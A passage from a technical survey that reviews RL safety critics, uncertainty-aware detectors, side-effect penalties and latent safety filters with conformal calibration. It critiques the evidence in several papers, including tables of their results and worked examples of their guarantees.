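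All the cart's mistakes happened while the safety policy was in control, so the critics had predicted danger, but too late. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues present a failed episode as typical, in which the critics disagreed sharply before the mistake. They conclude that the safety policy had probably received little training in those states, and suggest adding the critics' disagreement to the switching rule.

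That suggestion is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. In the same episode, disagreement rose and fell as control passed between the two policies, because the goal-seeking policy kept heading for states that the safety policy had seldom visited. A rule based on disagreement might therefore intervene often in harmless situations. Testing this would require comparing disagreement in failed and successful episodes.

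*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) trains critics to disagree in unfamiliar conditions. The method collects data in a normal simulator and in one with altered physics, such as a heavier robot. The critics fit their usual targets on the normal data. On the altered data, an extra loss term pushes each critic's prediction away from its target. The developer then measures the critics' disagreement on a small dataset from the environment where the robot will work. If disagreement is below a threshold, the robot is ready for use. Otherwise, the developer adds the altered data to the normal data and continues training with a wider range of physics.

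This addresses the problem of critics that extrapolate alike, but it does not guarantee disagreement. The extra term pushes each critic away from its own target rather than from the other critics, so they could all move in the same direction. Danesh and colleagues also prove that the correct values change when the physics moves outside the trained range, but the five-critic example shows that this does not mean the critics will disagree about those values. The training also covers only the kinds of change that the developer thought to simulate.

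### Imagined runs that drift back to familiar states

The uncertainty discussed so far concerned real states or recorded data. With a world model, the state itself may be wrong, and *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) shows how an uncertainty estimate can miss that error. The paper studies the kind of world model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined runs. Five extra networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement was the measure of uncertainty.

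The researchers trained agents on four simulated tasks, with five runs per task. From each run they selected ten starting states with very low disagreement and ten with very high disagreement. They let the world model imagine 50 steps from each, repeated this ten times, and then played the same actions in the simulator. A decoder translated the latent states into body positions for comparison.

Disagreement was high at first from the unfamiliar starts but soon fell to the level of the familiar starts, where it stayed low throughout. The error in the body positions kept growing in both cases.

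Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the model tends to move towards latent states that were common in training. Suppose an arm sweeps sideways into a vase. A model trained mostly on successful lifts may soon predict an ordinary scene with the vase upright. The five networks' predictions then agree, because ordinary scenes are easy to predict. The evidence for this explanation comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which the researchers treat as suggestive. By contrast, when a comparison model used body measurements instead of images, its predictions from unfamiliar starts became unstable and its uncertainty remained high.

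The imagined runs also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. This result does not depend on the decoder, which has errors of its own. When the model received a real observation before each prediction, it predicted rewards accurately. Drift towards common states could explain the bias towards high rewards, since the states a trained agent commonly visits are mostly good. For a safety critic, the equivalent error would be an imagined run in which a dangerous action leads back to safety.

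Berger and colleagues did not test an ensemble of critics, but the critics in one would probably agree with each other as well, because they would all receive the same familiar-looking latent states.

A mechanism could use the highest disagreement in an imagined run instead of the latest. That would help with runs that start in unfamiliar states, but not with runs that start in familiar ones, where disagreement never rose. A filter that looks one step ahead from a real observation is less exposed to the problem, because the model has had no time to drift. The problem may also depend on the type of world model, since disagreement between random seeds was a useful warning in Hansen and Wang's world model.

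### Watching transitions instead of values

Another approach checks whether the environment is behaving as it did in training, without using the critic. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) trains five networks to compress and reconstruct each next state, given the state before it. The networks reconstruct unusual transitions much less accurately than common ones, so the detector raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold.

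A detector of unusual transitions can catch errors that an ensemble of critics would miss. If a robot's wheels start to slip, its critics may still agree on the value of a familiar state, but the next state will differ from what usually follows. If a normal move leads towards a region where the policy has no data, however, the critics may disagree while the detector finds nothing unusual until the robot gets there. The detector can also give an unnecessary alarm, for example when a nudge that breaks a vase one time in five does break it, and the critic has already accounted for that risk correctly.

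Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes per task. Half of the episodes were unaltered, and the rest had random disturbances or changed physics, such as different gravity. The table compares the detector with UBOOD, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Unfamiliar states: transitions | Unfamiliar states: UBOOD | Changed physics: transitions | Changed physics: UBOOD |
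|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Pendulum | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The two methods detected unfamiliar states about equally well in three of the tasks. The transition detector was clearly better when the physics changed, as one would expect.

Prashant and colleagues also claim to guarantee a detection rate. They set the threshold using reconstruction errors from the training environment, a form of the conformal calibration that some robot filters also use. For a guaranteed rate of 90%, they choose a threshold that only 10% of these errors fall below. The guarantee assumes that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones. The calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so they cannot be used to check this assumption.

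The guarantee is weak even when the assumption holds. With a single network, 90% of *familiar* transitions would also raise an alarm. Raising alarms at random 90% of the time would give the same detection rate. Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms but can also reduce detections. If each error exceeded the threshold 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would do so only 59% of the time. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed rate entails many false alarms. The scores in the table are therefore better evidence for the detector than the guarantee is.

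Transition detectors also need an observed transition, so they can raise an alarm only after the robot has acted. A counterfactual state has no such transition. If a detector were applied to a world model's output instead, it would check whether the predicted step looks normal, and a wrong prediction can look normal.

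## Simulator tests of safety critics and side-effect penalties

In a few simple simulated systems, researchers can calculate the true safety value of every state and compare it with the safety critic's estimate. In more complex simulators, they usually count the failures or side effects that remain when an agent relies on the critic. A low count is weaker evidence that the critic is accurate, because the count also depends on the policy, the fallback and the difficulty of the task.

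### Safety critics compared with the true safety value

In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) trained a safety critic for a simulated racing car. They first compared three training rules on two small problems with known answers. In the first, a particle moves along a line and has to stay between −1 and 1, and it can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. A particle at 0.5 moving right at speed 1 needs a distance of 1²/2 = 0.5 to stop, so it can stop right at the boundary. At speed 1.2 it needs 0.72 and will overshoot by 0.22. The distance to the boundary is 0.5 in both cases, so the critic has to learn how speed affects safety. The second problem uses Dubins' car, a simple constant-speed car model that also appears in tests of latent safety filters. The critic has to predict whether the car can reach a circle by steering.

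All the critics learned from the same random actions. One used the safety Bellman equation from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to track the worst margin. Another used SQRL's rule to predict a discounted probability of failure. The conservative critic added a CQL penalty to SQRL's rule, with the sign reversed so that the critic would overestimate risk.

The score was the probability that a critic rates a random safe state as safer than a random unsafe one. The Hamilton-Jacobi critic scored close to 1 on both the particle and car problems, with little variation between runs. The SQRL critic did reasonably well on the particle problem but worse on the car problem, and the conservative critic consistently did worse than the SQRL critic.

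Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winning critic had an advantage, because it received the distance to the boundary during training while the other two learned only whether a failure had occurred. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the equation. The test was also easier than most real uses, because the researchers knew the best safety action in every state and used it in the training targets. This avoided a major source of error in the fixed-dataset experiments, where a learned policy could select actions with wrongly favourable values for the targets.

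The score also measures only how well a critic ranks states, whereas a filter compares each value with a fixed threshold. In theory, a predicted risk of 0 separates safe states from unsafe ones in these problems, but SQRL's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

The conservative critic overestimated risk, as intended, but by uneven amounts, which can make a critic rank states incorrectly by risk. Suppose a critic predicts a risk of 0.3 for a safe state and 0.6 for an unsafe one. If the penalty adds 0.5 to the first and 0.1 to the second, the predictions become 0.8 and 0.7, and the safe state appears riskier. Chen and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 5 and selected 0.01, the weakest.

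Even the Hamilton-Jacobi critic did not learn correct values for the particle in states where failure was unavoidable, because episodes ended at the boundary and the data did not cover that region. In safe states, it correctly indicated which way to accelerate. A fallback that follows such a critic has good guidance while failure can still be avoided, but may have none for limiting the damage once it can't.

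A calculated safety value also proved unreliable on the race track. Chen and colleagues computed it for a simplified car model and used it to decide when to override a learning driver. At first, the driver completed almost 80% of a lap with the override, compared with just over 5% without it, but drove at less than 10 km/h. As the driver learned to go faster, it completed less of the lap. The simplified model did not include loss of traction, so the override's hard braking and steering made the car spin. A critic that learned from camera images and speed recovered more smoothly and performed better.

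### Critics that overestimate the risk of failure

The conservative rule in that comparison came from *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The agent in that paper learns by acting, and its only safety information is whether it has failed. It executes a proposed action only if the action's predicted risk is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise it draws another action, and if none of 100 attempts is acceptable, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

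The threshold depends on how often the agent has recently failed:

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the failure rate that the developer will tolerate. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the agent has recently failed at least 3% of the time, the threshold is zero or negative, so no action with a positive predicted risk passes. The agent then takes the action with the lowest predicted risk out of 100, which favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Biasing the critic towards overestimating risk helps offset this.

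Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the next policy's failure rate is at most

χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · c/(1 − γ)²

In this bound, δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and c is the largest average change in risk that the new actions cause in any state. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much riskier the policy's actions are than its predecessor's. With the experiments' settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × c. If an update raises the risk in even one state by one percentage point, this term is 14, which is useless as a limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. Δ would have to be at least 0.14 to cancel it. The theorem therefore gives little assurance for realistic updates, and the support for the method comes from the experiments.

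The tests covered five simulated tasks: two where an agent had to avoid traps, two where a robot arm pushed a block, and one where a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Its closest competitor, which used the disagreement among 20 critics instead of a conservative penalty, also reached a failure rate near zero, but much later in training.

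Improving safety did not generally reduce the final reward, which was similar to or better than an ordinary learner's. A stricter χ led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite a few times early on, because a critic that learns only from failures needs some before it can predict them. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, giving the agent 1,000 labelled records at the start substantially reduced early failures.

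It is less clear how much of this came from the conservative penalty, because Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.5 and 5. They measured failures, not the critic's error, so their results are compatible with the poor ranking Chen and colleagues found. An agent that keeps collecting data can correct some bad predictions, and a filter can benefit from pessimism even when the critic ranks states imperfectly.

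### Errors in predicted cost

Some agents have a cost budget instead of a limit on the probability of failure. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) uses a critic to enforce such a budget during Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores many possible sequences of actions. The critic first learns from an accurate simulator. The planner then uses a faster but less accurate one, so the critic evaluates imagined states.

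The planner drops an action if the cost so far plus the discounted predicted future cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, the plan has cost 0.5 after two steps, and the critic predicts a further cost of 0.7. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the total is 0.5 + 0.95² × 0.7 = 1.13, so the planner drops the action. If the true future cost is 0.4, the total is 0.86, and the agent has given up a plan that was within budget.

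An underestimate instead leads the planner to keep an action that breaks the budget. During training, the agent may then take that action in the accurate simulator, and the resulting data will correct the next version of the critic. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that repeating this process will eventually produce a critic that keeps the agent within budget.

The argument is a proof sketch and assumes that an underestimate, once corrected, does not return. In a neural network, an update for one action can change the predictions for others, as the work on self-excitation showed. The correction also works only for states the agent reaches in the training simulator. Overestimates are harder to correct, because the agent avoids the actions that would expose them.

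To limit errors on unfamiliar inputs, the method uses several critics and ignores their prediction when they disagree too much. In one test, a rover had to collect good rocks, and every sensor measurement used up part of a budget. The rover exceeded its budget with a disagreement limit of 0.1, but with a looser limit of 0.5 it stayed within budget and had far fewer violations. The stricter limit did worse because it discarded most predictions, including most of the warnings, and the planner keeps an action when it ignores the critics' prediction.

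Errors in the training simulator also mattered. When the simulator overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor by up to 32.5%, the critic relied too heavily on the sensor, and there were more violations than when the overstatement was at most 11.7%. A small error was harmless in a grid world where wind could push the agent into unsafe squares. The true chance of a push was 30%, but the training simulator set it at 25% and the planner's simulator had no wind. Over 100 episodes, the critic kept the agent off the windy route, and there were no violations. An earlier method that took its cost estimates from the planner's simulator sometimes used that route and violated the constraint.

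Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, explain why cost critics tend to underestimate costs when trained on a fixed dataset. A policy that minimises predicted cost selects actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. This mirrors the overestimation of rewards, but is worse for safety because the agent compares the cost estimate with a budget.

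DRCORL estimates an action's cost by averaging the predictions of several critics and adding a multiple of their standard deviation. Disagreement therefore raises the estimated cost, whereas in C-MCTS it can let the action through. This safeguard would still fail if all the critics agreed on the same wrong estimate. DRCORL also trains the cost critic pessimistically and keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data.

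The table gives costs on four simulated robot tasks, where the limit is 1. BCQ and BEAR, the earlier methods that restrict unseen actions, have an added cost penalty here. CPQ uses a conservative cost critic.

| Robot | Imitating the data | BCQ | BEAR | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.36 | 8.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 19.04 | 63.94 | 104.45 | 14.7 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 12.14 | 14.92 | 124.05 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
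| Walker2d | 5.38 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

DRCORL was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on every task. CPQ's results show that a conservative cost critic can be too cautious on one task and too permissive on another. On Ant, CPQ incurred no cost but earned less reward than the worst run in the data. On HalfCheetah, its cost was nearly 15 times the limit.

These results do not show that cost underestimation caused the violations, because Guo and colleagues did not compare the critics' predictions with actual costs, and DRCORL differs from the other methods in several ways. The argument for a downward bias is sound in principle, but the size of the bias in these tasks is unknown.

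### Predicting the next state or judging the action directly

A filter can use a world model to predict the next state and evaluate that state, or it can use a critic that takes the proposed action as an input. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated four-legged robot. The critics predict whether the robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. The state-only critic evaluates a next state predicted by the standard physics simulator, while the state-action critic learns the effect of an action from recorded outcomes.

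Ju and colleagues trained the critics on flat ground and then added uneven ground, stronger pushes or random changes to the robot's actions. The state-action critic led to clearly better results under pushes. With random changes to the actions, it did slightly better when the changes were rare but worse when they were frequent. They attribute this to the disturbed action being one of the critic's inputs.

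One run shows how the state-only approach can fail. For a short period, the critic gave the simulator's predicted states a safety score of about 0.5, but the states that actually followed scored close to 1, and the filter changed the robot's actions unnecessarily. The same critic scored both, so the difference was due to the predicted states. The run does not show whether the score of nearly 1 was correct.

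Ju and colleagues also compared their state-action critic with SafeFall, an existing predictor of falls.

| Measure | State-action critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | State-action critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 8% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 7% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
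| Steps of warning before a fall | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The state-action critic missed fewer dangers and flagged them earlier, but it raised more false alarms. Its rate of missed dangers more than doubled on uneven ground, which was absent from training. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because the error rates are inconsistent with the accuracy. A critic that misclassifies 8% of unsafe episodes and 7% of safe ones should have an accuracy of about 92%.

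A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best trade-off in changed conditions. With 50 steps, the critic tended to be too pessimistic, and the extra interventions lowered the reward and sometimes the robot's success rate. False alarms can therefore be harmful for a walking robot, because correcting a good step can upset its balance.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) depends on the difference between the value of acting and the value of doing nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP with learned values in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent is rewarded for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones, but not for leaving green patterns intact,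 so damage to them counts as a side effect.

The test measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with those in a counterfactual simulation of the same level running without the agent.

The earlier version of AUP used several random goals in tiny grid worlds. SafeLife has billions of states, and values for such goals would take far too much data to learn. The researchers instead used a single auxiliary goal and trained in stages:

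1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. An encoder network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward.
2. A Q-network learned to predict the future auxiliary reward over the next million steps.
3. The researchers froze the Q-network. The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty based on the frozen network's values.

They compared the results with PPO, a standard algorithm, trained without a penalty.

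| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with random sources of yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

AUP therefore worked in a far more complex environment than before, without any information about which side effects mattered. But its effect varied widely, and on the last task three-quarters of the side effects remained. With a simpler penalty on any change from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects on the last two tasks, where little changes unless the agent acts. But it also earned less reward, and usually none when there were random sources of yellow cells.

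The agents in the table were tested on the levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, which ranged up to a new level in every episode. AUP's worst setting still had fewer side effects than PPO each time.

Turner and colleagues suggest that a poorly learned Q-function explains some of the weaker results. They base this on tests in which they increased the encoder's output from one number to as many as 64. The auxiliary rewards became harder to learn, and side effects generally increased.

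An example shows how inaccurate values could have this effect. Suppose the true difference from doing nothing is 0 for a harmless action and 1 for a harmful one, and the network's error in each difference is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The penalty is then always 2 for the harmless action and either 3 or 1 for the harmful one. Both actions are penalized by 2 on average, so the penalty no longer protects the green cells in particular.

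Freezing the Q-network could make such errors persist. The network learned from states visited by an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal. The final agent had a different task and could reach other states, but its experience there was never used to correct the network.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Changing the encoder also changes the auxiliary goal, and the new goal might depend less on the green cells even if the Q-network learned its values perfectly. The researchers did not compare the Q-network's predictions with actual auxiliary returns. They could have done so by starting two copies of the game from the same state, acting in one and doing nothing in the other, and then pursuing the auxiliary goal in both. The explanation also does not account for the differences between tasks, since the Q-network had the same amount of training on most of them.

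Four or eight auxiliary Q-networks worked worse than one, although additional goals had helped in the small grid worlds. According to the paper, the encoder produced only one number in this test, so the additional networks did not learn substantially different goals. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether more varied goals would help. The worse performance is consistent with noisy predictions, because AUP averages the sizes of the differences, so positive and negative errors do not cancel.

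### Inferring unseen constraints from better alternatives

AUP is designed to avoid harm without a definition of what counts as harm. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) instead infer the unknown rule from an expert who follows it. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, needs only safe demonstrations and a known reward, and it assumes that no nearby option that obeys the rule is better than what the expert did.

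Suppose an operator always carries a cup 12 centimetres above the table, although a lower path would be faster. If the operator wants to finish quickly, some constraint must rule out the lower path. The method learns a model of the robot's movements from the operator's demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby paths with a higher reward. It treats these paths as evidence of what the constraint forbids, and trains a network to separate them from the demonstrations.

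The training also uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. If a small change to the demonstrated path would increase the reward, a constraint must be blocking that change. If the path is well inside the permitted region, the constraint should not affect it. The training penalises the network when its inferred constraint does not fit these conditions or forbids a demonstrated action.

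In simulated control tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that their method infers constraints more accurately and produces safer behaviour than existing offline methods, which also need data from policies that may be unsafe. If the expert is merely inefficient, however, the method may treat a harmless improvement as forbidden. It also depends on the learned model's predictions for paths that the expert never took. If the model wrongly predicts that such a path would be slower, the method will miss the evidence that something rules it out.

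Using a critic to estimate the reward after the end of a short simulated path can add another source of error. If the estimate is too high, a poor alternative can look better than the expert's path, which leads the method to infer a false constraint. Conservative Q-values would be risky here because estimates that are too low can make a forbidden shortcut look unattractive, and the method could then miss a real constraint.

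## Tests of latent safety filters in simulation and on robots

Latent safety filters depend directly on a critic's values for imagined states. Since 2025, researchers have tested these filters on simulated cars, where they can calculate the true answer, and on robot arms, where they count spills and collapses. Several filters set their thresholds by conformal calibration.

### Conformal calibration

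Conformal calibration turns a score into a yes-or-no test with a stated error rate. Suppose a developer can score how strange a robot's run looks and wants a threshold that at most 10% of ordinary runs exceed. The developer scores 30 ordinary runs not used in training and sorts the results. A new ordinary run's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 31 positions below, between or above these scores. The probability that it is no higher than the 28th-lowest score is therefore at least 28/31, or about 90.3%, so the developer uses that score as the threshold. For N scores and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

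This argument works for any score, including a useless one. It requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that swapping it with one of them would not change the probabilities. The stated error rate is therefore not guaranteed for runs of a different kind. Steps within a run are not exchangeable because each depends on the steps before it, so robotics researchers often calibrate on whole runs.

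### The original filter and unfamiliar objects

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter, which has no measure of uncertainty, on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a disc. The world model was trained on 2,000 runs of random steering, and the filter received only images and the car's heading. Compared with the calculated safety value, the critic wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A critic that was given the car's true position and dynamics made about as many errors (1.1% and 0.8%). A critic trained on imagined states can therefore be accurate when the data cover the relevant states and actions well.

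In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Over 50 runs, the failure rate was 36% without a filter, 20% with the latent safety filter, and 28% with a SQRL critic. A stricter threshold lowered SQRL's rate to 22%, but the arm then left the task unfinished 70% of the time.

On a real arm, the filter supervised a policy that lifted an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, losing a single sweet in three of those four. The researchers then replayed a recorded spill with other bags. The filter prevented the spill with Skittles bags of new colours and with a black cloth on the table, but not with classic or peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. They attribute the failures to the world model being unable to predict how the stiffer bag would move, even though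 the image encoder recognised a similar object.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a gap in the training data can make an unsafe action look safe. Their simulated car has to avoid a disc and a rectangle, but it never enters the rectangle in the training data. When the world model imagines the car driving into the rectangle, the car jumps to a safe position in the next frame. A critic trained on these imagined runs would learn that driving into the rectangle leads to safety.

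The predicted state after the jump looks familiar, so a check on that state alone would miss the problem. Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, instead checks the whole transition, from the current latent state and the action to the next latent state. Five or ten small networks learn to predict the next latent state, each giving a mean and a spread. The uncertainty score u is a divergence between their predictions:

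u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy here measures how spread out a prediction is. If two networks predict positions 2 centimetres apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the score is 0.38; the maximum for two networks is 0.69. If each standard deviation is 5 centimetres instead, the score falls to 0.02, because both networks predict a largely random outcome and their predictions mostly overlap. The score is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty and exclude chance variation.

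UNISafe then treats an uncertain transition as a failure. With a threshold ε and a positive constant κ, the safety margin becomes

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

If the ordinary margin ℓ(z) is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.7 and κ is 1, the new margin is −0.2. The safety Bellman equation carries this negative value back to earlier states, so the critic learns to assign negative values to states from which the robot cannot avoid an unfamiliar transition.

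Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε. In a test with a Jenga tower, for example, the researchers took 30 held-out runs and found, for each one, the score that 90% of its steps stayed below. They set ε to the 28th-lowest of these scores. This guarantees that a new run of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of staying below ε on at least 90% of its steps.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but it does not establish how often the filter will catch unfamiliar transitions. Even an infinite threshold, which would catch none, would satisfy it. In one of Seo and colleagues' tests, the critic for a simulated car rated 5% of unsafe states as safe with the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 preserved the guarantee, since even more familiar transitions stayed below it, but the critic rated 56% of unsafe states as safe. The calibrated threshold worked well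 in this test because unfamiliar transitions happened to score much higher than familiar ones.

They also varied how much dangerous driving the data contained. The expert runs never entered a state from which a crash was unavoidable, while some of the random runs did. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states. A critic that guesses would score 0.5.

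| Random runs added to 1,000 expert runs | Original filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

UNISafe helped when the data contained few dangerous states and made no difference when they contained many. With 50 random runs, its fallback policy kept the car safe for 82% of 181 difficult starting positions, compared with 63% for the original filter. However, the experiment used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map, which a developer could not do for most real robots.

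### Pulling blocks from a stack

In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues compared several filters over 1,000 starting arrangements. Two of the filters used critics trained with the penalties from CQL and COMBO instead of an uncertainty score.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
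|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL | 33% | 63% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 41% | 47% | 12% | 55% |
| Original latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The COMBO filter overrode more than half of the actions, yet the arm failed as often as it did with no filter. Seo and colleagues explain that a conservative penalty biases the safety values, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. They chose new thresholds from calibration data, but changing a threshold can correct only a bias that is the same everywhere. The CQL result is harder to interpret because its critic also trained without imagined states.

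A version of UNISafe that did not separate chance variation from epistemic uncertainty failed slightly less often, at 18%, but ran out of time in 28% of runs. Separating the two therefore mainly helped the arm finish in time.

The results also depended on the policy that the filter supervised. With a policy that imitated 200 safe demonstrations, the original filter increased the failure rate from 44% to 51%. With UNISafe, the rate was 15%, though 28% of runs timed out. The original filter's fallback policy may have chosen actions that its critic overvalued.

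In the Jenga test, a real robot arm had to pull a block from the tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 runs, 90 of which were failures. The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The failure rate was 8% with UNISafe and 82% with the original filter, even though they had given the original filter a stricter threshold to compensate for its inflated values. This is strong evidence that the uncertainty score helped on that tower, but the blocks were arranged nearly the same way every time. The comparison also does not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt safe play, because every replayed sequence was a known failure.

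Seo and colleagues add a rule for cases where the filter may be unreliable. If even the fallback action's uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the robot stops and asks for help. In their demonstrations, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour but stopped when the camera images differed greatly from the training data.

### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

UNISafe fixes its threshold before the robot starts work. A filter can also learn from its errors while the robot is running, using *adaptive conformal inference*. This method does not need exchangeable data, but it controls only the average error rate over a long period. It keeps a working error rate aₜ and updates it after every step:

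aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the target rate, λ is the size of the adjustment, and missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the allowance for it and 0 otherwise. A lower working rate leads to a larger allowance. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. Four successes offset one miss, so in the long run about one step in five is a miss.

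Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this to a filter called ACoFi. After each step, they calculate the critic's training target from the state that the robot actually reached, and compare it with the earlier prediction:

Score = max { Q(z, a) − target, 0 }

If the critic valued an action at 0.5 and the target turns out to be 0.3, the score is 0.2. ACoFi then raises the threshold for the next action by an amount based on its past scores. In two simulated driving tasks, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

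The target contains the critic's own value for the new state, so the score measures whether the critic's values are consistent from one step to the next. Suppose a vase is starting to tip, and the critic wrongly gives a value of 0.5 before the step and a target of 0.6 after it. The score is 0, and the filter does not become more cautious. Huriot and colleagues' guarantee, which they describe as soft, has the same limit because it bounds how often the *learned* value falls below a predicted level.

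Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested the original filter, UNISafe and ACoFi on a simulated car that reaches a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. All three let the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe's networks had learned from runs without the patch, and they diverged no more inside it than outside. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car began to slide, because the critic estimated that the car was becoming safer.

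The filter can detect the world model's errors more directly by comparing the latent state the model predicted at each step with the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. The distance between them rose sharply when the car reached the patch.

### Searching for a dangerous state nearby

Cao and Bansal use this distance to decide how cautious the filter should be. Instead of the value of the predicted state ẑ′, their filter uses the lowest value that it can find nearby:

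Cautious value = min of V(z) over all z within distance r of ẑ′

Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius r from recent prediction errors. For example, suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4 and the filter requires at least 0.15. While the model predicts well, r is small, the lowest value within r of the predicted state may be 0.3, and the filter allows the action. After several bad predictions, r grows, the region may include a state with a value of −0.1, and the fallback policy takes over. Conformal calibration on held-out runs sets a maximum for r, and the filter starts at that maximum because it has no recent errors yet.

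The search still relies on the critic, so if the critic overvalues every state in the region, the lowest value will also be too high. The region can also contain latent states that don't match any possible scene, though a low value there causes at worst an unnecessary intervention.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Over a run of T steps, with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps is at most

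α + α_run + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT)

Here α_cal and α_run are the two error rates that set the maximum radius, one across runs and one within a run. In the robot tests, α was 0.2, λ was 0.05, and α_cal and α_run were both 0.25. For a run of 150 steps, or ten seconds, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.56, so the theorem allows the error to exceed the radius on more than half of the steps. Even this bound holds with only 75% probability. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which they may not once the filter starts overriding actions. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this and say that their method does not formally guarantee safety, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

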